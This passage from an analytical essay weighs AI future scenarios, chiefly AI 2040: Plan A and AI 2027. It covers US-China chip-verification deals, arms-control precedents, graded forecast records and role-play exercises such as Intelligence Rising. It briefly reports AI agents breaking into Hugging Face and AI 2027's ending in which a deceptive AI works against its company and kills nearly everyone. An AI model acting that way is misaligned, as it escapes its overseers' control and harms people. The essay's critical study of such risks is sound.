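A convincing story has a likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5, so it raises the estimate only from 10 percent to about 14 percent. A failed attempt has a ratio of 10/40, or 0.25, and lowers the estimate to about 3 percent.

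The result depends mostly on how often infeasible plans pass. In a harder test, with opponents who try to break the plan, perhaps 80 percent of feasible plans and only 20 percent of infeasible ones would survive. Surviving would then raise the estimate to 31 percent. Failing would still lower it to 3 percent, because feasible plans would again fail one quarter as often as infeasible ones. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo called for policymakers to test their plans this way, in war games where somebody's job is to make the plan fail.

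Revision makes a finished story weaker evidence about the plan its author began with. If authors can keep redrafting, they might eventually produce convincing stories for 98 percent of feasible plans and 85 percent of infeasible ones. A convincing story would then raise the estimated chance that a plan is feasible to only about 11 percent. But redrafting can also improve the plan, as it did when writing *AI 2040* revealed the missing technology.

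It is even easier to write a convincing story about an infeasible plan if the author can assume that the hardest step succeeds. If infeasible plans produce convincing stories as often as feasible ones do, a convincing story is no evidence that a plan is feasible. The value of *AI 2040* as evidence therefore depends on which steps it assumes will succeed.

### The deal in *AI 2040: Plan A*

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the story year by year. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. AI dominates the 2028 election, and in 2029 the president proposes a joint slowdown to China, which accepts. Companies stop training new models while inspectors count chips, and most of the world joins the agreement. Research resumes openly in 2030. By 2035, AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the members pause again to learn how to make it trustworthy.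 In 2040, they begin a careful move to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in about 2030. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

The two governments don't trust each other, so the agreement relies on objects that are hard to hide. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

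1. The two countries take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can ensure that every chip goes to a licensed buyer.
2. They find the existing chips. Most are in huge data centres that use as much electricity as a whole power plant produces, and sales records lead to many of the others.
3. They move the chips to data centres that both sides can inspect, with devices that reveal what the chips are doing.

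Alexander says this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. Hamamoto gives a slightly different figure, taken from the main text, where each side becomes confident within a year that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent. With either figure, a secret project is still possible. Alexander says the authors calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason the slowdown can't last forever.

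The plan also covers the deal's collapse. Both governments would hold switches that can destroy the data centres built under the agreement. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its new centres in Mongolia, beside China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its machines abroad to keep its rival from seizing them, and both would return to roughly the computing power they started with.

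China's agreement is one of the steps the authors worked hardest to justify. Alexander writes that America is "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably and will cheat if they would gain by it. The authors think China would accept because it shares America's fears about the speed of AI and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. They stipulated that the American president chooses well, so they did not have to give the president a similar motive.

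### The authors' own odds

The authors have estimated how likely governments are to reach the deal and how long it might last. According to Hamamoto, five of them put the chance of Plan A happening at 3 to 15 percent, and all five think an almost unrestrained race is the most likely outcome. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, give 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it". Kokotajlo raised his own estimate from 15 to 18 percent after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

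Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the project's own estimate that the deal has about a 48 percent chance of breaking down or badly weakening in its first decade. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the plan's authors rounds a co-author's estimate to about 50 percent. In the story, the deal lasts from 2029 to 2040. By these estimates, even if governments signed the deal, it would be about as likely to break down or badly weaken before 2040 as to last.

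| Question | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Will Plan A happen? | 3–15% |
| Would the deal collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years? | About 48% |
| Would the future be great if the United States attempted Plan A from early 2029? | 42% |
| Would it be great if a ten-year version went well and followed the story? | 95% |

The estimates in the last two rows come from different people. Lifland estimated 42 percent, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives 95 percent. They may disagree, but they also answer different questions. Lifland's figure covers everything that might follow an attempt, including bad implementation and collapse. The 95 percent figure assumes that events follow the plot, which is the only version of the future that readers of the story see.

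The 3–15 percent range doesn't measure feasibility in Lawford-Smith's sense, because it includes the chance that no president will try. A plan with a 5 percent chance of happening might succeed half the time if somebody tried it. Lifland's estimate comes closer, although it depends on how good the future would be as well as whether the deal would hold. He gives an unrestrained race only a 10 percent chance of a great future, so he favours attempting Plan A even after allowing for failures. He says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures.

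A failed attempt could be worse than none, which was Gaus's worry about valleys. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the deal holds back software while the world keeps adding chips. Total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and about a hundredfold again by 2040. If the deal then broke down, the race would resume with far more computing power. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that a hundred times as much computing power would make AI research about ten times as fast, so a final sprint to superintelligence that would have taken a year could take about five weeks. The switches and the sites in Mongolia and Canada are meant to prevent this, so the plan depends on their working when relations between the two countries are at their worst.

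### How much of America the author can make wise

Friedman's main objection is that a story meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy depends on. Kokotajlo acknowledged to Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend".

Part of the assumption is harmless, because *AI 2040* is advice to American policymakers. Advice can assume that its readers will follow it, as a recipe does. If a president asked what would happen after an offer to China, it wouldn't help to answer that the president might not make the offer.

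But the president is only one of the people who act wisely in the story. As Friedman points out, private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts protect property, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. The deal would also have to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036. A president in 2029 can choose to negotiate, but can only predict how 67 senators will vote and what the next president will want. The story treats their cooperation as something the president can choose.

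Some of these people would have good reasons to resist. Under the plan's rule of "total research transparency", companies would have to reveal nearly all their methods, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* acknowledges that they might oppose this. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that if voters in 2028 feared AI and disliked its makers, a candidate could outdo every rival by promising to take over the companies. The reader thought American law would allow this and doubted that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. Whether or not this is likely, asking "what happens next?" should turn up responses like it.

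The authors seem to know that this is their weakest area. One of them writes in *Additional research for Plan A* that they are especially uncertain about American governance, which is further outside their expertise. Later in the story, new technology makes politics easier. AI forecasters advise voters and politicians, and *Plan A by AI 2040* also predicts reliable lie detectors for AIs and humans. Lie detectors would make treaties easier by letting leaders prove their sincerity, but the two governments have to sign this one before those inventions arrive.

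Friedman also doubts that the two countries would reach a deal, which is the part of the story that is supposed to be believable. Two countries can share a fear and still have no bargain that both would accept. Suppose the United States will sign only if it keeps a lead of at least four months in AI, while China will sign only if that lead shrinks to two months or less. No treaty can satisfy both, however good the inspectors are. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American methods and time to catch up, and Friedman expects the United States to reject a deal with these concessions.

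American leaders might accept a deal that left them a lead of only one month if they decided that racing would probably kill everyone. Kokotajlo thinks they have reason to accept such a deal, because a country's own AI could turn on it or help its leader seize permanent power, whereas nuclear weapons pose little danger of either kind to the country that owns them. Friedman calls the expectation that leaders will adopt this view an "awakening" theory of politics. He argues that Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that foreigners inspect.

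Kokotajlo has since told Lawfare that he might regret having almost nothing important happen in the story until the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One of his reasons, according to Rodriguez and Cox, is that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. If he is right, an American government could begin without China's consent, but it would still need the consent of many Americans, which the story takes for granted.

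### Who decides what to ban

A story can also skip the rules for settling disagreements. Inspection shows each government what the other is doing, but they must still decide what to allow. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the authors' own summary of what happens when one side dislikes something: "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it."

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* examines a scene set in 2031. A Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want a ban, since a system that keeps learning may become dangerous after it has passed its safety tests. The American president calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and eventually Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

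The critic argues that a real agreement should limit this kind of bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures are meant to do. In Plan A, two governments that cannot agree have no option between arguing and destroying each other's data centres. A government that foresaw this would hesitate to sign. The threat is also harder to manage than nuclear deterrence, because radar can detect missiles in the air, but the only sign of a dangerous AI project might be a panel of experts who disagree. Friedman adds that valuable and deliberately vulnerable data centres might tempt one side to strike early, or might be destroyed because of a false alarm.

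One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The author added that even a loose arrangement, with open research and case-by-case bargaining, would improve on the present race. This may be true, but it doesn't address the critic's doubt that governments would sign such a deal. They won't sign it merely because doing so would make the world better.

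The same critic could not tell which parts of the story were predictions and which were hopes. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists this among the common complaints. According to Hamamoto, the authors recommend carrying out Plan A and predict the effects that follow. This distinction is clear in 2029, when an American president makes an offer, but much less clear once dozens of governments are running AI development together. In the story, these governments consistently make sensible decisions. America cannot make those decisions alone, so they should count as predictions, but the authors give little reason to expect wisdom from a body in which the members with more bargaining power prevail.

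Whether China would want to sign is also disputed. The critic put America's AI lead at about eight months, was unsure whether it would grow, and noted that China leads in batteries, robots and many other industries. A confident China might see no need for such an intrusive treaty. The plan's author agreed that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but said it would strengthen America's, because whoever is behind has more to gain from a deal. But both countries must be willing to sign at the same time, and if only the country that is behind wants a treaty, the country that is ahead will refuse, whichever one it is.

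### The same problem in a treaty's terms

It is harder to leave the rules out of a treaty than out of a story. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the example treaty mentioned earlier, limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model and bans research that leads towards superintelligence. Under those terms, the Chinese company's discovery in 2031 would probably be illegal from the start, and the two leaders would have less to argue about.

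This clarity has drawbacks, which the treaty proposal acknowledges. The world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose sensitive information. A ban might also stop research that would have made AI safer. *AI 2040* expresses some sympathy for a complete halt but says that even a well-run one might collapse within about a decade. It favors continuing to improve AI cautiously so that researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones.

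The treaty and the story cannot replace each other. A lawyer can check the treaty for a missing definition or a loophole, but its articles apply only after governments have signed, and its authors accept that the political will to sign does not yet exist. *AI 2040* at least describes a sequence of events leading up to the signature, which critics can dispute. One way to test either document is to apply the treaty's rules to a hard case from the story and see whether they settle it. Another is to write a story about how the treaty's signatories came to sign.

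### The record of arms control

Readers can check both documents against the history of agreements that governments have signed and broken. Alexander considers arms control the clearest precedent for the risk that the deal would collapse.

| Agreement | Time from opening talks to signing | Time in force before a party left or suspended it, or it expired |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 3 months | 13 years |
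| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 2½ years | Nearly 30 years |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | 6 years | 31 years |
| START I, 1991 | 9 years | 15 years |
| New START, 2010 | About 1 year | 12 years, when Russia suspended it |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | About 2 years | A little over 2 years, when the United States left |

Five of these six agreements lasted at least ten years, which looks better than the 48 percent chance of failure that *AI 2040* raises as a concern. But the table lists only famous agreements that governments signed, and leaves out talks that failed. An agreement can also last without being obeyed. The United States accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty years before it ended.

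The agreements also required much less. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Plan A would open nearly all the world's AI computing power to permanent monitoring, beginning in the first year of the deal. The Washington conference shows that rivals can agree within months on something large and expensive, in that case the size of their battle fleets. But the rivals could count each other's battleships from the dockside, while much of the equipment for monitoring AI chips doesn't exist yet. Friedman cites the project's own assessment that core work on verification has not started or is behind schedule.

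The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) rejects the comparison with weapons. It argues that counting and capping AI makes little sense because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapons, and that countries compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories and skilled people. This argument is weaker against Plan A than against a treaty that tries to count AI systems, because Plan A counts chips. But it does identify a real difference between missiles and AI chips. A government saves money by limiting its missiles, which earn nothing. Businesses run on AI chips, so a government that limits them or opens them to inspection gives up income and exposes its economy.

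Nuclear restraint was already in decline when *AI 2040* came out. New START expired in February 2026. Seven months later, Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reported that the United States, China and Russia were all seeking to upgrade their arsenals. Plan A depends most on cooperation from these governments, and they are now less willing to accept limits on weapons they have understood for eighty years.

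In Rodriguez and Cox's interview, Kokotajlo prefers to compare Plan A to the coordination between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. The two countries had been hostile until shortly before, and the Soviet Union spied on its ally throughout, but their officials worked together constantly without relying on a single treaty. This refutes the claim that hostile powers can't coordinate closely on something vital. It is weaker support for Plan A, because the German army was already deep inside Soviet territory and Soviet leaders didn't need persuading that the danger was real. The partnership also broke down soon after the common enemy surrendered.

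### Small steps or the whole plan

Friedman would begin with steps close to the present. Governments could notify each other of large projects, open a few civilian data centres to inspection, set up crisis hotlines and test AI systems for the same dangerous abilities. Each concession would be reversible, and Plan A would be at most a distant endpoint. This approach is close to Gaus's advice, because governments could see the result of each step before taking the next.

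Negotiators needed nine years to produce START I, and Kokotajlo sees about an even chance that AI companies will fully automate their research by the end of 2028. If they do, they might build superintelligence long before a cautious series of agreements could address it. But if powerful AI is twenty years away, there is little reason to stake so much on one huge agreement. So people who agree about how governments behave may still disagree about Plan A because they expect powerful AI at different times.

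Alexander defends publishing the plan even if leaders would reject it today. He cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, when governments adopt whatever plausible plan is available. The story can be unlikely and still serve this purpose, but the plan has to work when a government adopts it, because a president in a crisis will have no time to invent the monitoring devices. Dave Friedman, who objects to the plan, also considers verification research a sensible investment. The research would support his small steps as well as the grand bargain, and governments can pay for it now without waiting for other countries to agree.

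## How accurate have written scenarios and role-play exercises been?

Nobody can yet check *AI 2040: Plan A* against events, because the deal it describes begins in 2029. But since 2021 Kokotajlo has been writing stories about AI that give dates for events, and all the dates in one story and some in another have now passed. He offered both as his best guess about what would happen, so it is fair to judge them by how often he was right and whether he was right about the things that matter for coordination.

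### The arithmetic of detail

If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80 percent likely once the steps before it have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 percent. An author with good reason to believe each step should still expect the story as a whole to turn out false.

| Chance of each step, given those before it | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
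| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued against *AI 2027* by multiplying probabilities. He supposed that the darker of its two endings needs eight things to happen. He gave each a 5 percent chance, which he thought was generous, treated them as independent for simplicity, and got about 4 in 100 billion. The result depends almost entirely on the 5 percent figure. With 80 percent instead, the same calculation gives 17 percent. The eight things are also unlikely to be independent, since a company whose AI is excellent at programming has a better chance of automating the rest of its research.

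He also wrote that if any single step fails, the entire scenario fails. That is true if the scenario is a claim that everything will happen exactly as written, but few forecasters would claim that about a story. A scenario that is almost certainly false as a whole can still be right about most of what it describes. If each of ten steps has an 80 percent chance of happening, independent of the others, about eight should happen, and there is an 88 percent chance that at least seven will.

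A scenario can predict a trend correctly but get its cause wrong. In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, companies produce AI agents by training language models to play games such as *Diplomacy*. Companies did produce useful agents in 2025, but trained them on mathematics, programming and web research.

A mistaken assumption does more damage to a plan than to a forecast. The forecast of AI agents turned out right despite a mistake about how companies would train them, but Plan A would fail if the Chinese government refused to sign.

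### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote what seemed to him a plausible account of the next year, then continued year by year until he reached 2026.

In *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025), an outside grader assessed the first three years of the scenario. The grader picked out 35 statements that could be right or wrong, and gave each 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. The grader also rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1 (something people already knew) to 5 (something with no trend behind it).

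| Year described | Right | Ambiguous or nearly right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

(The bottom row adds up the yearly figures. The grader's own totals line has 8 and 6 where this table has 9 and 7, which leaves out two predictions.)

Kokotajlo got more than half of his predictions right, which is impressive for a story about a technology most people had not yet used. All seven of his wrong predictions were at least speculative, so he didn't miss anything that experts already agreed on. The share he got right fell each year, as expected when later events in a story build on earlier guesses. But each year had only nine to sixteen predictions, so the decline could partly be chance.

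The grades are rough. The grader decided what counted as a prediction, spent about an hour scoring and relied mostly on intuition. Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, saw the first version, and the grader changed several scores afterwards. One of the predictions the grader considered furthest off was that excitement about chatbots would fade in 2024 as unrealistic hopes failed to come true, but a reader replied that it seemed completely right.

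The technical predictions seemed more accurate to the grader than those about society. Kokotajlo's own review, in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), mostly fits that impression. He had foreseen training runs costing over \$100 million, models that write notes to themselves before answering, and groups of AI agents that check one another's work. But he had expected a flood of AI propaganda, and an internet split into separate systems for liberals and conservatives by 2026. He thinks he was probably wrong about both, though he is unsure how much covert propaganda goes unnoticed.

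Kokotajlo suggested that one reason for his mistake was that he saw technology companies using their moderation rules to favour the left in 2021 and assumed they would continue with better tools. Several of them later became neutral or supported Donald Trump. He had similarly extrapolated spending on AI from research on how fast companies were scaling up their models, and that trend held.

His best prediction about governments was that the United States would restrict China's access to AI chips. It did so in 2022, two years earlier than in the story. This prediction concerned rivalry, and the graded years include no comparable test of whether rivals would cooperate.

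### How the authors wrote *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo used the same method for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), with four co-authors and far more preparation. They report that they wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next one, and so on to the end, then scrapped the result and did it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

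AI 2027 was written without a particular ending in mind, and its first ending was grim. In that "race" ending, the leading American company, called OpenBrain, keeps using an AI that may be working against it, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. A "slowdown" ending was added later to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. In this ending, OpenBrain stops using the AI and builds safer systems. The United States and China reach a deal, but only after both have superintelligent AI to help them negotiate it.

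The two endings are therefore evidence for different things. The authors arrived at the race by repeatedly asking what would happen next, so it reflects their view of what was likely. They chose the slowdown because it was hopeful, then looked for a believable route to it, which took several attempts. It supports the claim that coordination is possible. The choice the website offers readers between the endings is not evidence that they are equally likely.

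*AI 2027* has AGI arriving in 2027, which its authors considered the single most likely year. Their medians were later, because much of the remaining probability was spread over many later years. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the story stayed in 2027 because that was still his most likely year, and partly because changing it would have been annoying. The authors therefore thought the real world would probably move more slowly than their story.

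### Grading *AI 2027*

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, compares the actual rate of change on each measure with the rate in the AI 2027 story. A score of 1 means that progress matched the predicted pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. In February 2026 the overall result was about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and the project judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on schedule. In August it repeated the exercise with newer predictions and got roughly 70 to 90 percent.

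| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best AI scores 85% on a standard test of fixing software by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company has yearly revenue of \$18 billion by late 2025 | About \$20 billion |
| It is worth \$500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was by October |
| Its rivals are 3 to 9 months behind | The top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart |
| The best Chinese models are about 6 months behind in mid-2026 | About 4 months on one index, which may understate the gap |
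| China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority by mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

The headline figure depends on choices that reasonable graders could make differently. Seven of the 15 predictions scored in February concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating the result. Averaging the individual predictions instead would have given 75 percent (the mean) or 84 percent (the median).

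The length of programming tasks that AI can complete grew at 66 percent of the pace in the graph originally published with *AI 2027*. But that graph contained an error, and growth was 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of the *AI 2027* model that reached the same milestone in 2027. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, objected that the 65 percent figure depends heavily on test scores and data centres. An outsider now runs the *AI 2027 Tracker*, which gives each prediction one of six statuses and lists the evidence for and against it.

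The last row of the table is the most relevant to coordination. In the story, China "wakes up" in mid-2026 and turns its companies into something like a national project, which makes the race harder to stop. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that they would probably have heard by now if this had happened. The failed prediction is consistent with other evidence that China's government has not been racing for superintelligence, and the rival in the story was more determined than the real one. However, one failure doesn't prove that the writers are bad at predicting governments, and China could still do this later than predicted.

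Few other predictions about governments can be checked yet. Governments in *AI 2027* make their most important choices, including whether to slow down and whether to bargain, in 2027 and later. A good record so far is therefore evidence that the scenario's authors understand AI progress, but much weaker evidence that they know how presidents and party leaders will respond to it.

### Forecasts that kept moving

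Kokotajlo and Lifland have also revised their forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, moving them later during 2025 and then earlier. They forecast when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and in August it was November 2027. Lifland's median in August was January 2030, and he gave a 10 percent chance that the automated coder would come after October 2070.

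In August the group reported that its three ways of estimating the date gave Kokotajlo similar answers, which made him somewhat more confident. The three estimates were based on how long a task AI can finish, how much AI speeds up programmers, and how much money AI earns.

Less than three months later, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated after an 11-week study of Anthropic that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who noted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less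 than 4 percent.

By the November update, every contributor expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, defined as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. AI's contribution to its own progress had been among the measures furthest behind *AI 2027*, but it was now five months ahead of the story.

METR's estimate is uncertain. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) points out in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumed difficulty of the test questions. METR presents the 80 percent as a guess. It also concluded that growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless cite several simpler extrapolations that mostly point to 2027 or 2028.

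Orzack and Sober's objection to robustness applies here, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and fed them into the same model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes that the authors may have unconsciously chosen inputs to confirm what they already believed.

The same update also changed what the forecast assumes. The forecasters realised that they had never settled whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, so they now forecast what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The forecast for 2027 therefore assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and it is not evidence that a slowdown won't happen.

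### What the critics found

The most detailed outside criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the physicist took apart the computer model behind the scenario's dates. One part of it assumed that the length of task AI can handle starts at 15 minutes and first doubles after 4.5 months, with each later doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. The doubling times then form a series:

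> 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so AI can handle a task of any length by then, whatever the starting point. Even if AI could handle only a nanosecond's work today, the curve would reach a trillion years of work before the 45 months were up.

Anyone who accepts the curve has implicitly accepted that superhuman programming is less than four years away, whatever present AI can do, because the date comes from the 4.5 months and the 10 percent. The original model treated the 10 percent as certain. The physicist allowed that the curve might be a reasonable approximation over a short period, but found little evidence for choosing it over others. The forecasters gave it about a 40 percent weight, so their dates did not depend on it alone. Lifland checked the critique for errors, agreed with parts of it and changed the model.

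Marcus complained more broadly that the story skips its hardest steps. Each new AI is far better than the last, but the reader learns little about how OpenBrain achieved this. He expected the timeline in *AI 2027* to be too early by years, if not decades.

The criticisms of the method still stand, but the expectation of a long delay now looks wrong, since progress at 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace means a delay of months. A forecaster can reach a roughly correct date with a faulty model, and in at least one case the *AI 2027* authors' judgement did better than their equations. When the scenario came out, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, although the model gave December 2028. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth, but by November he expected something more advanced in 2027.

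### Scenarios that are not forecasts

Governments often use scenarios for a different purpose, which is to test their policies. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for officials to use in this way. It identifies six important and uncertain factors, including how far countries will cooperate on AI, and combines them differently in each future.

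| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Cooperation between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Moderate |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Weak |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Strong |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Weak |
| Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | Weak |

The Office first developed this method in 2023, with more than 70 experts. Five uncertainties, each with two extremes, gave 32 combinations. The team removed those that seemed incoherent, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. CFG, a European think tank, built its own AI scenarios in a similar way, starting from 25 factors.

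Varied scenarios help an official who wants a policy that works in all of them. But because the experts voted for variety, the number of scenarios with weak cooperation isn't evidence of how likely it is. The scenarios also aren't evidence of what causes cooperation, because its level is an input. In the only scenario where AI takes off, countries race and neglect safety, but the team could have written one in which they become alarmed and cooperate.

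The Office says that its scenarios are not predictions and that it has not estimated their likelihood. They therefore can't be graded as Kokotajlo's stories were, and Augmented Growth would not be wrong if 2030 looked different. The Office is less cautious in its accompanying list of findings, where it states that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that global competition is expected to continue. Those are forecasts, and they need support from the Office's research rather than from the five stories.

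### When players choose the moves

A single author who writes both sides of a negotiation has to guess how each would respond to the other. In a role-play, different people make those choices, and they can surprise whoever designed the exercise. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether this gives better predictions, using a method they call *simulated interaction*:

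1. The researchers write a short description of a real conflict, disguised so that players won't recognise it, and of the role each party plays in it.
2. Players take on the roles, then meet and bargain as the real parties might.
3. Whatever the players decide is the forecast.
4. Other groups play the same conflict, to see how often they reach the same decision.

Green's first large comparison, published in 2002, covered six conflicts and had people choose from a list of possible outcomes for each. In one conflict, artists had occupied part of a museum to demand financial support from their government. In another, American football players wanted 55 percent of their teams' revenue.

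| Method | People | Forecasts | Correct, averaged over the six conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 290 | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists' judgement | 21 | 99 | 37% |
| Role-play | 933 | 158 | 64% |

Most of the role-players were students with no special knowledge of the conflicts. Green and Armstrong later found that experts relying on unaided judgement did little better than students, and that neither group did much better than guessing.

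In a later test, published in 2011, they asked people to think hard about how each party to a conflict would see the situation before predicting what it would do, much as a novelist does. Over nine conflicts, students who did this were right 33 percent of the time and naval postgraduates 31 percent, while random guessing would have scored 28 percent. Groups who played the roles were right 60 percent of the time. Imagining each party's view seems to be a poor substitute for role-play.

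The 2002 comparison includes 158 role-play forecasts but covers only six conflicts. Groups that play the same conflict are not independent tests of the method, because a description that happens to lead players towards the right answer helps every group. Critics have objected that the comparison tested a few game theorists rather than game theory, since a theorist who reads a short description and picks an outcome hasn't necessarily built a model. Green and Armstrong promote the method as well as test it, so more trials by other researchers would help.

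The conflicts were also much simpler than a race to build superintelligence. They involved a few parties with familiar aims, and most centred on one main decision. A student playing the Chinese government in 2029 has to invent far more than one playing someone who wants more money or resents an employer. A role-player who misunderstands a party's aims may bargain realistically but still reach the wrong result. Even in the simpler conflicts, about two in five forecasts were wrong.

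### Intelligence Rising

The best-known role-play about an AI race is *Intelligence Rising*. Teams play governments and AI companies, mostly American and Chinese, and move through the coming years in turns. They decide what to research, how much to spend on safety, and whether to make deals, spy or sabotage. A facilitator decides what happens when a team tries something the rules don't cover.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues, describes what facilitators learned from 43 games over four years. In these games, races were destabilising, and good endings almost always required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. International agreements recurred, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Theft and sabotage by hackers often mattered, and an unexpected crisis could change the direction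 of a game.

Some of these observations reflect the players' choices, and others reflect the rules. If the rules make a disaster likely whenever a team builds powerful AI without enough safety research, races will tend to end in disaster because the designers decided that they should. But the designers did not decide how the players would act. Many players race even though they know the rules, and some reach an agreement. This is modest evidence for a mechanism claim, that people in competing roles feel pressure to race even when they understand the danger.

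Role-play exercises provide only modest evidence because the players' situation is artificial. The players are often people with an interest in AI policy, they lose nothing if the game ends in catastrophe, and they can walk across the room to talk to their rivals. Being able to talk so easily probably makes agreements easier to reach than they would be between real governments, though the wish to win the game may make them harder.

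Facilitators have a large influence too. If a team secretly trains a model during a treaty, the facilitator decides, perhaps with the help of dice, whether the inspectors notice, much as the author decided it in advance in the Arden and Belmar story. Two facilitators with different views about inspection could get opposite endings from the same game with the same players.

Green and Armstrong could score their role-plays because the real conflicts were already over. Nobody can do that yet for a game about superintelligence, but organisers could test how much their own design choices affect the result. They could run the same game many times, assigning players and facilitators at random. In half the games, inspectors would usually catch a secret training run, and in the other half they would usually miss it. If agreements collapsed equally often in both halves, the players' distrust would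 be a more likely cause than weak inspection. If agreements survived mainly where the inspectors were good, the result would depend on how well real monitoring technology works, which running more games cannot establish.

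## Do stories change beliefs by more than their evidence warrants?

A forecaster's record should affect how much weight readers give a scenario, but many never check it. A well-told story can persuade them even if its author knows little. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s. Most of their experiments show that stories change beliefs, but fewer show that stories change them *too much*, because showing that requires knowing how much the beliefs should have changed.

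### An invasion of Poland

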